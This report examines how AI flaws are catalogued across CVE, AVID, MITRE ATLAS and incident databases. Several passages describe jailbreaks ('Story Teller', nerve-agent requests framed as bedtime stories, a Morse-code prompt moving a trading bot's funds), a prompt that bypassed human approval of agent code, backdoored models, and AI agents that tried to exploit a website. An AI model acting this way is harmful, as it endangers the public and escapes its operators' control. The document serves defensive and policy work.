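The CVE Board took up these questions after a session on AI at VulnCon, a vulnerability conference. On June 12, 2024, it decided to propose a temporary working group, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The group formed that August. By October it had a charter and a chair, and was considering basic questions such as what it means for a model to have a vulnerability. One early discussion concerned models that write insecure code. Because the same model also writes secure code, showing that it has a flaw might require statistics. CVE IDs are not for poor responses, according to the notes.

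In December a Board member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organizations might define the scope of CVE in AI, according to the CVE Program's notes. The working group, which by then had 30 members, had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able", including specific cases in which people would assign an identifier. The survey produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January 22. Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft of those notes, so it is unclear who found the results surprising. If people who volunteered to work on the problem disagree about concrete cases, hundreds of CNAs using their own judgment probably will too.

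The group moved on to defining terms such as "model" and "system" and to drafting a playbook. It planned to review a first draft on May 12, 2025, along with a proposal for tags to mark AI-related records, according to the CVE Program (2025). In late June the CVE Program was still waiting for a first draft, which it then expected in July.

According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, one of the group's early ideas was to split prompt injection into two categories. Cases that only get past a filter would generally not qualify for a CVE identifier, while those that expose personal data or reach hidden functions could. This fits the existing rule on detectors and explains why the Copilot flaw has an identifier and a typical jailbreak does not.

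On October 1, 2025, the Board saw a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It concentrated on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. That is close to the position of NVIDIA, whose researcher Erick Galinkin had helped present the group's work in 2024. The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

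More than a year later, the program does not appear to have published a final version. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) list no session on it three weeks after the Board saw the draft, and the program's long summary of its July 2026 forum on AI-found vulnerabilities doesn't mention it either. In the meantime, CNAs have only the general rules. These give little protection against delay, because people argue about whether a model flaw is a vulnerability, and the 72-hour deadline for assigning an identifier starts only after someone has determined that it is. The Board clarified this rule in January 2026, according to the CVE Program's minutes.

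### How many AI flaws are already in CVE

CVE records had no standard AI tag, so counting AI-related flaws meant classifying the records first. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 using AI agents, one of which proposed a classification and another criticized it. The categories were non-AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI, the last covering attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST.

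About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these, or 1.05% of all records, were traditional vulnerabilities. If the rest were all adversarial, there were around 670 in five years.

The smaller number is sensitive to labeling errors. If the agents wrongly marked just one in 200 ordinary records as adversarial, they would have produced about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group. The "adversarial" records also aren't all about model flaws, because prompt injection records usually concern an application. And the count can't include reports that CNAs rejected. Still, the result fits the working group's view that most of the problems are in the surrounding software, and it suggests that AI flaws added very little to CVE's noise before 2026.

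### What the disagreement turns on

NVIDIA's argument depends on the claim that a jailbroken model is working as designed. In one sense it is, since it applies its weights to the input, but a program with a buffer overflow also executes the instructions its programmer wrote, and people call that a flaw because the programmer meant something else. The SQL comparison has the same weakness, because developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests but don't build databases to refuse dangerous commands from an authorized application.

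Trained behavior can therefore breach a policy, at least if the developer has stated one. It is less clear whether such a policy counts as a *security* policy. "Never reveal one customer's balance to another" surely does, although an engineer should enforce it outside the model. "Never explain how to make a nerve agent" protects the public rather than the product or its users, and the CVE definition was not written with that in mind. Counting only explicit promises would also give developers an awkward incentive to promise less so that they can avoid CVE records.

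A record also has to identify what is affected, and here the five cases differ a good deal.

| Case | What is affected | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch loading | Versions 2.5.1 and earlier | Version 2.6.0 | Anyone running an affected version |
| Copilot leak | A hosted service, with no version for customers to check | A change on Microsoft's servers | Microsoft |
| Jailbreak | A named model, perhaps on a given date | More training or a filter, which may stop only some phrasings | The developer, or whoever runs an open model |
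| Backdoored model | One exact file | A clean copy | Everyone who downloaded it |
| Mail filter | The product up to September 8, 2019 | None named in the record | Mainly the supplier |

A vulnerability record can describe prompt injection precisely when the fault is in an application. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response center behind GCVE, includes a GitLab record that gives three ranges of affected versions. GCVE's listing of the same name includes a record for an Amazon toolkit for AI agents, in which a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of the code an agent runs. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. Both flaws are classified under a CWE entry written for language-model prompts.

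Jailbreaks are harder to count as well as to fix. The CVE rules count flaws separately if a supplier can fix them independently, but one round of training may block a thousand phrasings of a jailbreak or only half of them. A CNA that is unsure should use a single identifier. The rules don't require a fix to exist, and they don't automatically disqualify a flaw that every model shares. If there is no secure way to use a shared specification, one identifier covers all the products that rely on it. On that reasoning, a single identifier for "language models can be jailbroken" would be valid, but it would be useless to a patching team.

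To act on a CVE record, defenders need a way to tell whether they have the affected product. When the security company Expel ranked flaws in AI tools in *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, it checked whether three major scanners could identify each one. Customers can't scan for a jailbreak in a hosted model or install a fix for it. If such a jailbreak had a CVE record, an agency required to patch every known vulnerability might be unable to comply.

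A company that runs an open model on its own machines can do more, such as replacing the model or adding a filter. It can do the most about a backdoored file, because a scanner could recognize the exact file and the company could delete it. Backdoored files are the strongest case for giving a model a CVE identifier, and the case on which Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA come closest to agreeing. The existing rules permit it, so a CNA could start assigning these identifiers without waiting for the playbook.

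## Separate databases and reporting channels for AI flaws

A CVE Record can describe a backdoored model because the model is a specific file. Many other AI problems fit the format poorly, and other organizations have built databases and reporting channels for them.

Some AI harms, such as bias, involve no attacker and are not security flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by an American nonprofit, has a 2022 entry for gender bias in BERT, an early language model from Google. Two reports support the entry, each measuring the bias in a different context with its own data, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. NVIDIA classes bias, like memorized training data, as a statistical behavior that falls outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability and that application designers have to deal with. A company choosing a model may still want to know about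 the model's biases.

Jailbreaks raise other problems. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to look for a reporting channel at each company. And if a developer uses more training to cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%, a CVE Record has no natural place for that improvement.

To address these problems, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programs at AI companies with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared center to pass each report to every developer it concerns in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In the report, the finder identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and when and in what context it occurred, and names the policy that the behavior violates. The finder also estimates how severe and widespread the flaw is and who could be harmed. Reports of security vulnerabilities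 must include a working exploit, while reports of hazards with no attacker must include examples, material for reproducing them and a statistical argument that the problem is real. If someone has already suffered harm, the finder describes what happened. The statistical argument suits models better than anything in a CVE Record. The paper does not test whether developers would act on such reports.

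### Four registers

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI in use, which anyone can submit. In mid-November 2026, its highest-numbered featured incident was 1828, in which a safety-testing firm's AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July and put only 11 of them in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. One of the 11 concerned a Morse code prompt that reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

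These counts are a poor measure of how often harm happens. Much of the batch comes from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there.

AVID is closer to CVE. It covers general-purpose AI, including models, developer tools and agents, and it accepts accidental failures as well as attacks. It rebuilt its database in March 2026 and added 277 reports, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. AVID records single occurrences as reports and recurring failures as vulnerabilities. It has paused adding vulnerabilities because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, the same question that has held up the CVE AI Working Group.

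MITRE runs the other two registers. ATLAS is a catalog of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with defenses and case studies. It had 84 techniques and 42 case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in the phase that ended in April 2026. The November totals may already include some of those additions.

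AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE launched in September 2024, is a private exchange in which trusted contributors submit real incidents and receive anonymized data about other members' incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) compared it to MITRE's role in CVE, but the comparison is loose because anyone can read CVE records.

| Register | What it records | Who may submit | Checking | Size | CVE identifiers |
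|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI | Anyone | Labels show the strength of evidence | 277 reports added in March 2026 | Given where they exist |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | Anyone | Editors process submissions | Numbers up to 1828 | Absent from its incident titles |
| ATLAS | Attack techniques, defenses, case studies | Anyone may propose | MITRE decides what to publish | 84 techniques in November 2025, more since | Relevant only to some case studies |
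| AI Incident Sharing | Anonymized real incidents | Trusted contributors | MITRE sanitizes the data | No public count | Its data format can carry them |

### One flaw in CVE and in AVID

GPT Academic is an open-source tool for working on research papers with a language model. One of its plugins makes animations by running code that the model writes. An attacker could therefore write a prompt that made the model produce harmful code, which the plugin would run on the server. This is the same kind of system flaw as in the office assistant that runs whatever its model writes.

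The same flaw appears in both the CVE list and AVID's database. The CVE record, CVE-2024-10954, names the product and describes the flaw for people who may need to patch it. The AVID report, AVID-2026-R0018, is an "advisory" with the CVE identifier in its title. AVID's format also lets users tag a report with ATLAS techniques or with AVID's own categories of security, ethics and performance, so a researcher can find it alongside failures that have nothing to do with patching. The CVE record is about a year older than the AVID report, and someone who starts from it has to know already that AVID exists to find the report there.

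By contrast, AVID-2026-R0076 covers a jailbreak, a "Story Teller" tactic that gets past the safeguards of multiple models, much like the request for nerve-agent instructions as a bedtime story. AVID classes the report as a "measurement", meaning that it is backed by data, and it has no CVE identifier.

Of the first 251 reports that AVID numbered in 2026, 93 have a CVE identifier in their titles. Nearly all the other 158 are jailbreaks, prompt injections or results from garak, a program that tests language models automatically. AVID therefore duplicates part of CVE and adds a larger set of model flaws that CVE leaves out. Much of AVID's growth comes from importing other people's data, so the number of reports is poor evidence of how many people use it.

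### Efforts to connect them

CWE, MITRE's catalog of weakness types, already provides some common vocabulary. CWE-1427 covers software that fails to keep untrusted input from acting as instructions in a model's prompt, and CWE-1426 covers software that fails to check a generative model's output. An older entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that can be fooled by slightly altered inputs. When a CNA puts one of these numbers in a CVE Record, a defender can search for similar flaws across products. The CVE AI Working Group reviewed recent AI-related CWE entries in late 2024 and heard a briefing on ATLAS, according to the CVE Program's notes. The notes include no decision to link CVE Records to ATLAS techniques.

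The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, has set up a foundation for AI security that aims to coordinate the handling of flaws in AI agents, but this work is only starting. The alliance became a CNA in 2026. For now, its scope is limited to its own software tools, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), so it can't assign CVE IDs to flaws in other organizations' agents.

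The US government has focused on sharing information privately. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook describes how members can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities and what CISA will do with that information. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook creates no public catalog.

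In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Such centers let companies, usually in one sector, exchange warnings about threats. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber office, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centers could do the work. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, but a company that already belongs to one center may not want to report the same attack to two.

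A federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle opened under the Treasury in 2026. It is separate from the planned AI-ISAC, though the two are easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a platform for vulnerabilities that AI tools find in software, such as a bug in a bank's payment system. The platform apparently does not cover jailbreaks of the AI models themselves.

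### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced in May 2024 by Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have required CISA to start changing the CVE program within 180 days so that it covered AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable". CISA would also have had to identify the features that made CVE unsuitable for some of these vulnerabilities and develop another process for them. NIST would have had the same two tasks for the NVD.

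The bill defined a vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit against confidentiality, integrity or availability, which would have excluded bias. It would also have given NIST a year to build a voluntary public database of AI incidents, with one identifier for all reports of the same incident. Safety incidents, such as events that raise the risk of physical or psychological harm, would have had a separate class, which fits dangerous chemistry advice more easily than CVE does.

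The bill did not advance beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. Representatives Deborah Ross and Don Beyer sponsored a House version, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. A narrower House bill would have directed NIST to add AI systems to the NVD and to study voluntary incident reporting. It cleared the Science Committee on September 25, 2024, five days after its introduction, but AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no later action. All of these bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

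A successor bill appeared in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program, run by NIST with advice from CISA, for reporting and tracking "AI vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws" in a national database. That wording is closer to Longpre's broad idea of a flaw than to CVE's definition. The program would also support common definitions, which AVID is waiting for. The bill will lapse too unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

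### Scoring jailbreaks

Most severity scores in vulnerability databases come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On June 26 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the government to collect jailbreak reports in one place and assess their severity. Four days later Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026).

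The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A rater scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
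- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum gives a provisional level. Raters may raise it, for instance if no fix is expected, but may not lower it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0.

Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. In December 2021, before any tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior gets CJS-0. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but ratings go out of date as other tools improve, so somebody has to keep checking what those tools can do. The method also suits Anthropic, because a jailbreak that unlocks only what rival models already offer, as Amazon's findings in Fable 5 seem to have done, would score low or zero.

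The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the nerve-agent jailbreak. It gives jailbreaks a severity level but no name. Researchers send suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, and the draft doesn't give two companies a shared number for the same technique.

### Whether several registers split the record

A security team can look up one CVE number in its scanner, its suppliers' advisories and the NVD. If it looks up a jailbreak, it might find a tactic's nickname in AVID, a technique in ATLAS, a news story in the AI Incident Database and a severity level from the developer, with no easy way to tell whether all four concern the same jailbreak. CVE's founders faced much the same problem with security tools in the 1990s.

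Supporters of separate registers can answer that the registers can refer to one another. AVID's software already imports NVD entries by CVE identifier as well as ATLAS case studies, and Majumdar wants users to be able to apply several classification schemes to the same evidence. Cross-referencing works reasonably well for system flaws, though the references need checking. Two of AVID's reports on OpenClaw, an AI agent program, have the same title but different CVE identifiers, so either AVID copied a title wrongly or one flaw has two numbers. The argument is weaker for model flaws, because most jailbreaks have no identifier that more than one register uses.

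Defenders can miss a flaw even when it has a CVE identifier. Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many computers, had an interface that let anyone who could reach it run jobs without permission. The flaw was assigned CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers disputed that it was a flaw. According to Colter and colleagues, security scans left it out because of the dispute, so defenders who relied on them weren't warned, and attackers spent seven months stealing data and computing power from exposed machines. ATLAS now has a case study of the attack, which can help people recognize similar attacks.

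There is good evidence that people contribute to these registers, but much less that defenders act on them. The AI Incident Database has added 210 incident numbers since the end of July, and large banks and security companies have worked on ATLAS. MITRE's incident exchange was the most direct attempt to warn defenders quickly. Two years after its launch, MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents members have shared or whether a warning has ever stopped an attack.
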